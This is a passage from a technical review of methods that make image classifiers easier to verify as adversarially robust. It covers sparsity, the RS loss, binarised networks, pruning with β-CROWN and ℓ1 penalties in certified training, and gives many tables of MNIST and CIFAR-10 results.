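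|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Sparse control | 98.40% | 198.3 | 7.15 s | 9.41 s | 86.45–90.71% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | RS loss | 98.10% | 108.4 | 4.43 s | 1.13 s | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Sparse control | 97.75% | 160.9 | 5.14 s | 11.80 s | 77.99–83.83% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | RS loss | 97.33% | 101.5 | 4.34 s | 2.78 s | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Sparse control | 64.64% | 360.0 | 66.42 s | 21.75 s | 45.53–50.23% |
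| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | RS loss | 61.12% | 234.3 | 52.58 s | 13.50 s | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Sparse control | 50.69% | 665.9 | 73.28 s | 82.91 s | 7.09–31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | RS loss | 40.45% | 54.2 | 38.84 s | 22.33 s | 20.27–22.74% |

The number of unstable ReLUs predicts solve time poorly when the networks or perturbations differ. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the number for the sparse MNIST control fell from 278 to 161, yet solve time nearly doubled. The CIFAR-10 network with RS loss at ε = 8/255 had only 54 unstable ReLUs but took 22 seconds to solve, compared with half a second for an MNIST network with 101. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, which makes each linear program larger. Xiao and colleagues found that some problems with few binary variables took a long time to solve, and they could not explain why.

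Sparsity alone was not enough on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The verifier proved only 7.09% of images robust for the control, which had the ℓ1 penalty, the cutoff and ReLU pruning. Without an unpenalised network for comparison, it is unclear whether this result depended on the ℓ1 penalty.

The RS loss almost tripled verified accuracy to 20.27%, but lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points. It may also have made the network less robust. Its true robust accuracy is at most 22.74%, while the control's could be as high as 31.28%. The network with RS loss is still the better choice for someone who needs a proof, because only verified images count for that purpose.

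Simple interval arithmetic gave a more attractive compromise in this setting. The network had 277.8 unstable ReLUs, a clean accuracy of 46.19% and a verified accuracy of 18.90%. The improved version reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 54 and raised verified accuracy by 1.4 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost six points.

A larger network brought little benefit. Xiao and colleagues applied the RS loss to a network with four convolutional layers, using simple intervals to save memory. They verified only the first 1,000 images because building each problem took 2.6 to 6.7 minutes. On MNIST, verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 95.60%, slightly higher than for the small network. At ε = 0.3 it was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small network, although PGD accuracy was higher at 93.25%. On CIFAR-10, verified accuracy was 41.40% at ε = 2/255 and 19.80% at ε = 8/255, both below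 the small network's results.

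## Whether the speed-up holds for other networks and verifiers

Xiao and colleagues measured their speed-up on small networks with real-valued weights, using a verifier that solves linear programs. Other verifiers spend their running time on different computations, so the same zeros may speed them up more or less. The speed-up also depends on where the zeros are, and the clearest evidence of this comes from binarised networks.

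### Layer balance in binarised networks

In the networks that Jia and Rinard verified, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A hidden unit only has to count. An input with weight 1 adds one to the count when it is on, an input with weight −1 adds one when it is off, and an input with weight 0 has no effect. The unit then compares the count with a whole number b, the cardinality bound:

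y = 1 if l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≤ b, otherwise y = 0

Here lⱼ is xⱼ or 1 − xⱼ, depending on the sign of the weight. Some units use ≥ in place of ≤. Each zero weight removes one term from the sum.

Finding an attack on such a network is a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means finding a choice of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions, if one exists. A SAT solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Jia and Rinard's adapted solver, MiniSatCS, handles counts directly. For example, once b + 1 terms of a sum are set to 1, it can set y to 0 without values for the rest.

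The MiniSatCS results are for the two small MNIST networks described earlier, one sparsified by ternary quantisation and the other by BinMask, both without adversarial training. They cover 40 test images at ε = 0.1, with a limit of one hour per image.

| | Ternary quantisation | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zeros in the two convolutional layers | 16% and 40% | 91% and 90% |
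| Mean solve time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Median solve time | 4.28 s | 0.002 s |
| Ran out of time | 15% | 0% |
| Proved robust | 0% | 52% |
| Clean accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |

The six images that timed out account for 540 of the 756 seconds, which inflates the difference between the means. The medians still differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Convolutional layers matter so much because they reuse their weights. In this network, each weight in a first-layer filter appears in the sums for all 196 of the filter's positions, and each weight in a second-layer filter appears in the sums for 49. If we ignore the edges of the image, the number of terms the solver has to handle in each layer is the number of weights times the number of positions.

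| Layer | Weights | Terms if dense | Terms left, ternary | Terms left, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 256 | 50,000 | 42,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 (convolutional) | 8,192 | 401,000 | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 (fully connected) | 156,800 | 157,000 | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 4 (output) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 80 |
| Whole network | 166,248 | 609,000 | 309,000 | 71,000 |

The second layer has only 5% of the weights but two-thirds of the terms. Ternary quantisation leaves more than four times as many terms as BinMask, although the two networks have nearly the same share of zeros.

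A fourfold difference in size can produce a much larger difference in solving time, because the search can grow exponentially. Longer sums also weaken deductions: a second-layer unit has about 154 terms in the ternary network and 26 in the other, so the solver usually has to fix many more inputs before it can deduce the unit's output. But the two networks also differ in robustness. The solver proved no image robust for the ternary network, so some of the difference in time may arise because the images are harder to decide for that network. Each network also came from a single training run.

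The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the BinMask network had fewer zeros overall (79% against 82%) but took 0.003 seconds on average to verify, against 0.267. Three other solvers were also faster on the BinMask network. The mean time fell from 327 to 4 seconds for MiniSat, from 412 to 0.6 for Z3 and from 0.36 to 0.08 for RoundingSat.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap in verification time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a ternary network with 93% zero weights took 0.005 seconds to verify, and a BinMask network with 94% took 0.001 seconds. The ternary network was less accurate on clean images, at 89.53% compared with 94.31%.

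### Larger binarised networks

Balanced sparsity did not speed up verification for a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. In versions trained on MNIST without adversarial attacks, ternary quantisation left the convolutional layers with 9% to 28% zeros, while BinMask left them with 61% to 84%. The mean solve time was 2,522 seconds with ternary quantisation and 2,595 seconds with BinMask, and the verifier timed out on about 70% of the images in both cases.

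Jia and Rinard attribute this to the cardinality bounds, which averaged 115 and 119. For a unit with 200 terms and b = 100, the solver may need the values of 101 terms to determine the output. If b is 3, four terms equal to 1 are enough. They therefore added a training penalty of η max(b − 5, 0) for each unit, which lowers only the bounds above 5. The results below are for networks trained adversarially with BinMask.

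| Setting | Penalty η | Zeros | Mean bound | Mean solve time | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 82% | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 89.23% | – |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 87% | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 87.82% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 88% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | 15.32% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

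The share of zero weights hardly changed, so sparsity cannot explain the speed-up. On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, but it seems to have made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. Without the penalty, the solver proved none of 40 test images robust and left only 5% undecided.

Binarised networks can be verified much faster than the real-valued networks of Xiao and colleagues, but they are often less robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the smaller binarised design took 0.016 seconds per image in total, compared with 5.5 seconds for the real-valued network with the same layers, but its verified accuracy was 89.29% rather than 94.33%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verified accuracy was 26.13% for the binarised network and 45.93% for the real-valued one. At 8/255, the larger binarised network had slightly higher verified accuracy, with 22.55%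 against 20.27%. Jia and Rinard took the real-valued times from the original paper, so the times were measured on different computers.

Part of the speed-up also comes from rounding the input. Jia and Rinard rounded MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61, so a black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to black and the attacker can't change the background. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* that earlier verifiers for binarised networks either can't handle continuous inputs or cover only ℓ∞ perturbations. Their method avoids both limits by solving a relaxed problem, which makes it incomplete.

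### When PGD misjudges a binarised network

Exact verification showed that PGD can badly overstate the robustness of these networks. PGD needs a straight-through estimator to compute gradients here, and a common version blocks the gradient through any unit whose pre-activation is outside [−1, 1], even if a combination of pixel changes could flip that unit.

Jia and Rinard replaced this rule with a smooth slope, 1 − tanh²(αr), which never blocks the gradient completely. They first used α = 1, then chose α at the start of each epoch to make PGD as successful as possible. In a final version, they also trained on attacks the verifier found where PGD failed. The results are for the larger network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

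| Gradient rule in training and attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked outside −1 to 1 | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, α adjusted | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Smooth, α adjusted, with attacks from the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The verifier reached a definite result for every image, so verified accuracy is the true accuracy under attack. With the first rule, more than half of the images that the network still classified correctly under PGD had an adversarial example that PGD missed. The second network has slightly higher PGD accuracy than the third, although the third's verified accuracy is more than five points higher.

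A network with higher PGD accuracy can have lower verified accuracy, even when the attack uses the better gradients. In Jia and Rinard's tests of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, training at ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1 lowered PGD accuracy from 93.47% to 91.74% but raised verified accuracy from 89.29% to 90.24%.

### Verifiers that run on graphics processors

For real-valued networks, the leading verifiers no longer solve a linear program at every step. α,β-CROWN, for example, works with matrix products that a graphics processor computes quickly:

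1. Replace each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below its output and one that is never above it. The lower line is αẑ, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
2. Work backwards from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer, until the margin has a lower bound of the form a·x + c, where x is the image.
3. Minimise this bound over the box around the original image x₀. The minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁.
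4. Adjust the slopes α to raise the minimum. If it is positive, the image is robust.
5. Otherwise, split an unstable unit into its on and off cases and bound each case again. Extra variables β build the chosen states into the bound.

On a graphics processor, scattered zeros save little arithmetic, because a standard matrix product multiplies by zero like any other number. When Xiao and colleagues set tiny weights to zero, their verifier built its problems about four times as fast, but most of that gain should disappear there. Zeros can still help by tightening the bounds, which reduces the number of splits. Removing whole channels does save arithmetic, because it makes the matrices smaller.

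Better verifiers have also reduced the need for sparsity. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks, including one almost exactly the same size as Xiao and colleagues' small network. After plain adversarial training, α,β-CROWN proved 93.0% of 1,000 images robust at ε = 0.1, in 5.2 seconds on average. Xiao and colleagues' verifier had proved 19% with up to an hour per image. The newer network was trained against larger perturbations (ε = 0.3), which probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. At ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved only 8.2% robust.

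### Pruning tested with β-CROWN

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of sparsity with this kind of verifier. They used β-CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, the largest they could verify with 24 GB of graphics memory. In each of 16 rounds, they deleted a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the network. The verifier had 300 seconds for each of 200 test images.

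The results below are for deleting the smallest weights until 3% remained, with a one-step form of adversarial training. The perturbation size was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The last row is instead for a method that removes whole channels and keeps 35% of them.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Mean time |
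|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Dense | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% | 298 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weights deleted | 80.2% | 75.3% | 39.0% | 86 s |
| SVHN | Dense | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% | 294 s |
| SVHN | Weights deleted | 92.3% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 188 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Weights deleted | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Channels deleted | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |

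Accuracy under attack fell on all three datasets while verified accuracy rose, so the verifier must have proved robustness on images it could not previously decide. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable ReLUs generally fell as pruning continued, which supports the idea that zero weights help verification by tightening the bounds. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 20 points.

These networks were less sparse than the 3% figure suggests, because Li and colleagues pruned only the convolutional layers. The first fully connected layer kept all 204,800 weights, so about a third of the CIFAR-10 network's weights remained. The convolutional layers may well have been the right ones to prune, because they reuse their weights so often.

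Li and colleagues verified the network after every round of pruning, chose the one with the highest verified accuracy, and reported its result on the same 200 images. This favours pruning, since the dense network was verified only once. With 200 images, a verified accuracy of 23.5% has a standard error of 3 points, so neither the selection nor sampling error can account for a gain of 22 points.

The gains after certified training are less secure. On CIFAR-10, deleting 87% of the convolutional weights raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%. These are averages over five training runs, but still on 200 images. At ε = 8/255, verified accuracy rose by only half a point. The mean verification time was 6.7 seconds with or without pruning, so there was no speed-up to speak of. (The paper's abstract attributes its best gain of this kind, 8.2 points, to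 "standard training", but its tables show that the networks had certified training.)

Li and colleagues also combined pruning with the RS loss, which lowered verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.1% to 46.3%. They blame batch normalisation, because the loss can interfere with the learned scale γ of each channel. Their replacement divides both bounds by γ,

−tanh(1 + lu/γ²)

and does not let this term change γ. Verified accuracy then rose to 51.2%, one point above pruning alone and well within the error from using 200 images.

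Removing channels saved time most reliably. Every three rounds of pruning removed about 30% of the channels and cut an incomplete verifier's running time by about half for networks with certified training, and by 60% to 80% for those with adversarial training. Pruning also greatly reduced the memory needed, which had limited the size of the network.

### Deleting weights or units

The same contrast between weights and units appears with older verifiers. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) pruned fully connected networks trained without adversarial attacks and tested three verifiers on them at ε = 0.1, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. MIPVerify is Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, Marabou splits cases and runs only on a CPU, and ERAN has a complete and an incomplete mode. The first three columns count the problems solved on the smaller MNIST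 network, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the others.

| Network | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN, complete | ERAN, incomplete (mean time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 s |
| 90% of weights deleted | 8 | 5 | 14 | 0.23 s |
| 75% of hidden units deleted | 18 | 16 | 20 | 0.40 s |

Deleting units helped the complete verifiers more than scattered zeros did, even though it left nearly twice as many weights, because scattered zeros leave most variables and constraints in place. ERAN's incomplete mode does no search, so arithmetic takes up most of its running time. It took about 0.04 milliseconds per remaining weight in all three rows.

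Less extreme weight pruning barely helped the complete verifiers. With 70% of the weights deleted, Marabou and MIPVerify solved no problems and ERAN solved seven. Deleting units reduced accuracy under a one-step attack from 32.2% to 17.0%, while deleting weights raised it slightly to 34.6%.

Sparse matrices also caused numerical failures. MIPVerify sometimes returned invalid numbers, and its developers confirmed that badly conditioned sparse matrices were the cause. Marabou sometimes stopped at once and reported that no attack existed. If an attack on that image had already fooled the network, that answer would be a false proof. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as unsolved, but someone who relied on the tool's output alone might not notice the failure.

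### Sparsifying a finished network with a linear program

Deleting the smallest weights takes no account of what a verifier needs. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, instead look for new weights with a small ℓ1 norm after training is over. They keep 200 validation images and treat one layer at a time:

1. Minimise the sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights and biases.
2. Require each unit to stay on for the images where it was on, and off where it was off.
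3. Require the layer's outputs to stay within a chosen tolerance of the old ones, and the network to keep the correct label.
4. Fix the new weights and move on to the next layer.

With every unit's state fixed, all the conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the solution. The paper's title refers to "hard robustness guarantees", but these conditions cover only the unperturbed validation images.

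Most of the new zeros in the smallest network are probably in the first layer. A first-layer unit has 784 weights and a bias, and if the tolerance is zero, each validation image puts one condition on them. A linear program of this kind has a solution with no more nonzero values than conditions, so at least 74% of the unit's 785 values can be zero. A second-layer unit in that network has only 50 weights and a bias. If it is on for 51 sufficiently different images, its old weights are the only solution.

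The gains on the first incomplete verifier tested were large, but only for small perturbations. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 units, the share of MNIST images proved robust rose from 13.5% to 74.5% at ε = 0.02, but only from 0% to 2% at ε = 0.05. The paper's headline figure of 76 times as many verified images comes from the same network at ε = 0.03, where the count rose from one to 76.

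Results from an incomplete verifier don't show whether the network became more robust or just easier to bound. Baninajjar and colleagues therefore ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on their smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 50 units. They ran a query for each of the nine wrong labels for 200 images, with a limit of ten minutes per query.

| Original network | Sparse: robust | Sparse: attack found | Sparse: undecided |
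|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack found | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Undecided | 927 | 0 | 27 |

In 269 cases, the original network had an adversarial example and the sparse network provably had none, while the reverse never happened. This is a real gain in robustness, and the ℓ1 norm may explain it, since it limits how far an attacker can shift a first-layer unit. The number of undecided cases also fell from 954 to 288.

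Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine published networks that had been pruned by deleting the smallest 10% to 90% of their weights. None was easier to verify than the dense original. Small weights contribute little to the width of the bounds, and retraining can enlarge the remaining weights. Deleting small weights did help with Li and colleagues' networks, but those were adversarially trained and these were not. The linear program also made two adversarially trained networks easier to verify, with little change in accuracy.

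### Stable units without sparse weights

Liu and colleagues train for stable ReLUs directly, without a sparsity penalty. They call a unit consistent if it has the same on/off state for the original image x and a perturbed image x′. Training uses an attack to find the x′ that makes the units least consistent, then updates the weights to make them more consistent. Unlike the RS loss, this method requires no bounds.

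Consistency jumps between 0 and 1, so gradients can't improve it. Liu and colleagues replace it with the cosine similarity between a layer's pre-activations for x and for x′. This is a loose substitute. If two units have pre-activations (5, 0.1) for x and (5, −0.1) for x′, the second unit has switched off, but the similarity is still 0.999. The method may therefore work mainly by keeping pre-activations from changing much, which would also narrow their intervals.

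It did produce more stable units. The results below are for a convolutional network with 1.9 million weights, trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and verified at ε = 0.2 by α,β-CROWN with a 120-second limit.

| Training | Stable ReLUs | Verified accuracy | PGD accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 10.0% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 113 s |
| RS loss | 4.3% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 113 s |
| Consistency | 68.7% | 46.3% | 96.0% | 68 s |
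| Adversarial, combined with consistency | 80.6% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 25 s |
| RS loss, combined with consistency | 78.9% | 88.5% | 95.7% | 16 s |

The combined methods lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point on this network. But on the smallest network, combining adversarial training with consistency lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 by 7.6 points.

The RS loss looks surprisingly weak in these experiments. On the network the same size as Xiao and colleagues', it gave a verified accuracy of 3.9% at ε = 0.3, whereas Xiao and colleagues reported 80.68%. Xiao and colleagues also used an ℓ1 penalty, a weight cutoff and ReLU pruning, none of which Liu and colleagues mention in describing their baseline. Their comparison is therefore probably with the RS loss alone rather than the full recipe.

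### Does adversarial training make verification easier?

Liu and colleagues state that adversarial training "does not contribute to improving" verifiability. Xiao and colleagues argue that it helps because it makes weights sparser. Jia and Rinard found that training against larger perturbations made their binarised networks faster to verify.

Liu and colleagues' MNIST results include no ordinarily trained network, so they can't settle the question. A comparison with one would also be hard to interpret, because an ordinary network has few robust images and a verifier can often finish quickly by finding an attack. A short average time therefore wouldn't show how hard it is to prove robustness.

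Jia and Rinard's evidence is more direct because they compared MNIST networks trained at two perturbation sizes, verifying both sets at ε = 0.3.

| Network | Trained at | Zeros | Mean solve time | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | ε = 0.1 | 90% | 0.0713 s | 25.45% |
| Smaller | ε = 0.3 | 94% | 0.0006 s | 66.42% |
| Larger | ε = 0.1 | 91% | 0.1269 s | 40.14% |
| Larger | ε = 0.3 | 87% | 0.0039 s | 77.59% |

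Training against stronger attacks made verification much faster for both networks. But the larger network had fewer zero weights after this training, so sparsity can't explain its speed-up. Jia and Rinard suggest that a robust network reacts less to its input, which lets the solver learn simpler rules. All four networks also had a mask that could remove weights, and the larger two had the penalty on cardinality bounds.

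Adversarial training alone has a poor verification record on real-valued networks. At ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN verified 8.2% of images on a network that Liu and colleagues trained this way. On a network of the same size, the figure was 77.99% with Xiao and colleagues' older verifier, after adversarial training with the ℓ1 penalty, cutoff and ReLU pruning. About 37% of the ReLUs were stable in the first network and 97% in the second. The studies differ in other training details, but the first network was tested with the better verifier, which should have raised its figure. Adversarial training probably creates the robustness, while the penalty and ReLU pruning make it feasible to prove.

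Larger networks remain difficult even for current verifiers. When the network with 1.9 million weights was trained with adversarial training, the RS loss or consistency training alone, α,β-CROWN could not prove any image robust at ε = 0.3 within two minutes, although PGD accuracy was above 91% in each case. Combining the RS loss with consistency training raised verified accuracy to 38.9%.

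## Weight penalties in certified training

Adversarial training can produce a robust network that no verifier can prove robust, because the training loss does not include the verifier's bounds. PGD finds one high-loss point in the box around an image, so the adversarial loss is never more than the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses the verifier's bounds to compute a loss that is never less than the worst case, and minimises either that loss or a mixture of it and the adversarial loss.

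### The interval loss and two mixed losses

For an image with correct label y, let qⱼ be the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives on the margin between the correct logit and logit j. The interval loss, or IBP loss, is the cross-entropy computed from these bounds:

interval loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−qⱼ)), summed over the wrong labels j ≠ y

Each qⱼ is at most the true smallest margin, so the interval loss is at least the true worst-case loss. If every qⱼ is positive, the interval bounds alone prove that the image is robust.

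Training on this loss at full ε from the start is unstable because the intervals are initially very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased ε gradually and blended in the clean loss with a weight κ that fell from 1 to 0. Later work dropped the blending, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that blending gives better combinations of clean and verified accuracy.

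MTL-IBP, a method from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimises

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × PGD loss

This is pure interval training when α = 1 and adversarial training when α = 0. SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), first runs PGD, then computes the interval loss on a much smaller box around the point PGD found. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

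### Why the interval loss shrinks weights

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let wᵢ be the incoming weights of unit i, and let vᵢ be its output weight for the correct label minus its output weight for label j. If every unit stays on throughout the box, interval arithmetic gives the margin a radius of

ε Σᵢ |vᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖₁

Units that are always off add nothing to the sum, and unstable units add at most their own term. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the radii for a whole layer as rₖ = |Wₖ|rₖ₋₁, where |Wₖ| contains the absolute values of the weights. After two layers, the radii are therefore at most ε|W₂||W₁|**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. Each further layer multiplies this bound by another absolute weight matrix.

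The interval loss does not account for cancellation between weights. In the earlier example with hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), an attacker can shift the output by at most ε when both units are on, but the interval radius is 2ε. A single unit with weights (1, 0) and an output weight of 1 gives the same output with a radius of ε. Both versions have the same adversarial loss, but the sparse one has a lower interval loss.

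The interval part of the loss also acts on a weight much like an ℓ1 penalty. With two classes, it pulls each weight of an active unit i towards zero with strength sε|vᵢ|, where s = 1/(1 + exp(q)) and q is the lower bound on the margin. This pull does not weaken as the weight shrinks. For ε = 2/255, |vᵢ| = 0.1 and q = 0, its strength is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times that of an ℓ1 penalty with coefficient 10⁻⁶.

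Kaur and Salekin (2022), in *SparseVLR*, examined networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. As expected, these networks had many more near-zero weights than ordinarily trained ones, with magnitudes around 10⁻⁴⁰. Deleting the smallest 80% of the weights in a four-layer network, without retraining, lowered verified accuracy on MNIST only from 81.9% to 81.5%.

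The same deletion in a seven-layer MNIST network left clean accuracy at 97.7% but cut verified accuracy from 87.8% to 1.0%. Accuracy under PGD rose slightly, so neither of the usual tests would have revealed the drop. Kaur and Salekin verified with interval arithmetic, and a stronger verifier might have proved robustness for more inputs.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures tightness, which is roughly the true width of the outputs divided by their interval width. It is ½ for the cancelling version of the example and 1 for the sparse version. Interval training raises tightness, but the regularisation needed for high tightness severely reduces clean accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the leading methods under common conditions for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, and found that at small ε the networks with the lowest tightness had the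 highest verified accuracy. Penalising the weights further can therefore reduce accuracy.

### What an added ℓ1 penalty can still do

An ℓ1 penalty can keep shrinking weights after the interval loss has become very small, on images that the network already handles easily. If q rises to 10 in the calculation above, the interval pull drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, well below an ℓ1 coefficient of 10⁻⁶.

A weight penalty can also change weights that the interval loss cannot. *Certified Training* reports that, in a network with interval training, an average of 73.2% of the ReLUs were off throughout the box around an image. For that image, the interval loss gives those units' incoming weights no gradient. If a unit is off for every image, only the penalty can change its incoming weights. Setting them to zero makes the network smaller but hardly helps a verifier, which already replaces the unit with zero.

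The weight penalty matters more in mixed losses, where the interval loss has less influence on the weights. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP scales the gradient of its interval loss by 0.01.

Mao and colleagues give a different reason for using the penalty: to reduce overfitting. They searched for a coefficient that made training and validation performance roughly match. They were not aiming for sparsity, and their network, CNN7, is poorly suited to studying it. CNN7 has seven convolutional and linear layers, with batch normalisation before every ReLU, so the penalty puts no lasting pressure on individual weights to become zero, except in the last layer.

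### The coefficients in use

All the certified training methods in CTBench use an ℓ1 penalty in at least some settings. The table gives the coefficients that Mao and colleagues chose, in units of 10⁻⁶. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's smaller box.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
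|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| IBP and CROWN-IBP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| SABR | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| TAPS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| STAPS | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50 |

PGD has the largest penalty coefficient in every column, sometimes jointly with MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's coefficient matches PGD's only where α is 0.02 or 0.05, and is small or zero where α is 0.5. One would expect this pattern if the interval loss already has much of the same effect as the penalty, though Mao and colleagues did not test that explanation. The value of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 comes from the method's original paper.

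CTBench leaves out COLT, an older method that trains with a tighter relaxation than intervals, so COLT has no penalty coefficient tuned by the same procedure. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, COLT raises tightness much less than SABR or interval training does, but its networks are still about ten times as tight as those trained with PGD. An ℓ1 penalty might therefore matter more for COLT than for SABR or interval training.

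Mao and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect in interval training. The table compares verified accuracy without the penalty and with the best nonzero coefficient they tried. The last column gives the standard deviation over three random seeds for the tuned networks.

| Setting | No ℓ1 penalty | Best ℓ1 penalty | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.21% | 98.26% | 0.03 |
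| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.56% | 93.82% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.45% | 55.99% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.28% | 34.36% | 0.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 19.04% | 19.82% | 0.19 |

The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is the most convincing, because all three nonzero coefficients gave about 19.8%. The gain on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is smaller than the variation between seeds, and a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁶ lowered verified accuracy there to 54.11%. Choosing the best coefficient on the test images also favours the penalty slightly.

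The ablation covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the penalty set any weights to zero or made verification faster. No published ablation appears to isolate the penalty's effect for SABR, MTL-IBP or the other mixed losses.

The most thorough tuning so far, by Kaulen and colleagues, does not isolate the effect of the ℓ1 penalty. They searched ℓ1 coefficients from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ together with all the other settings, using 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. In discussing which settings mattered most, they name κ, α, the size of SABR's box, the perturbation size in training and the strength of the attack, but not the ℓ1 coefficient. This suggests that the penalty plays a minor role, but confirming it would require removing the penalty and changing nothing else.

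### SparseVLR

SparseVLR produces exact zeros in certified training by pruning, without an ℓ1 penalty. The user fixes the share of weights to remove, and the method works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random starting value, keep the largest ones across the whole network, and set the rest to zero.
2. For one epoch, train on a loss computed from CROWN-IBP bounds. Update every weight, including those at zero, so that the network becomes denser.
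3. At the end of the epoch, keep only the largest weights again, up to the chosen number.
4. Repeat, raising ε from zero to its full value over part of the training.

HYDRA also lets deleted weights return, but it starts from a trained dense network. Kaur and Salekin claim that skipping this dense pretraining halves the training time. Their method still updates a full set of weights in each epoch, so it does not save the memory that a permanently sparse network would.

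The table gives clean accuracy / verified accuracy in percent, averaged over five random starts. The perturbation size is 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 94.7 / 81.9 | 94.3 / 80.7 | 93.4 / 79.2 | 91.9 / 76.9 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 97.7 / 87.8 | 97.7 / 87.6 | 97.0 / 87.4 | 97.2 / 87.2 |
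| MNIST, ResNet | 96.4 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 84.9 | 96.1 / 84.6 | 95.1 / 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 40.1 / 28.5 | 39.2 / 28.1 | 38.7 / 27.6 | 35.9 / 26.6 |
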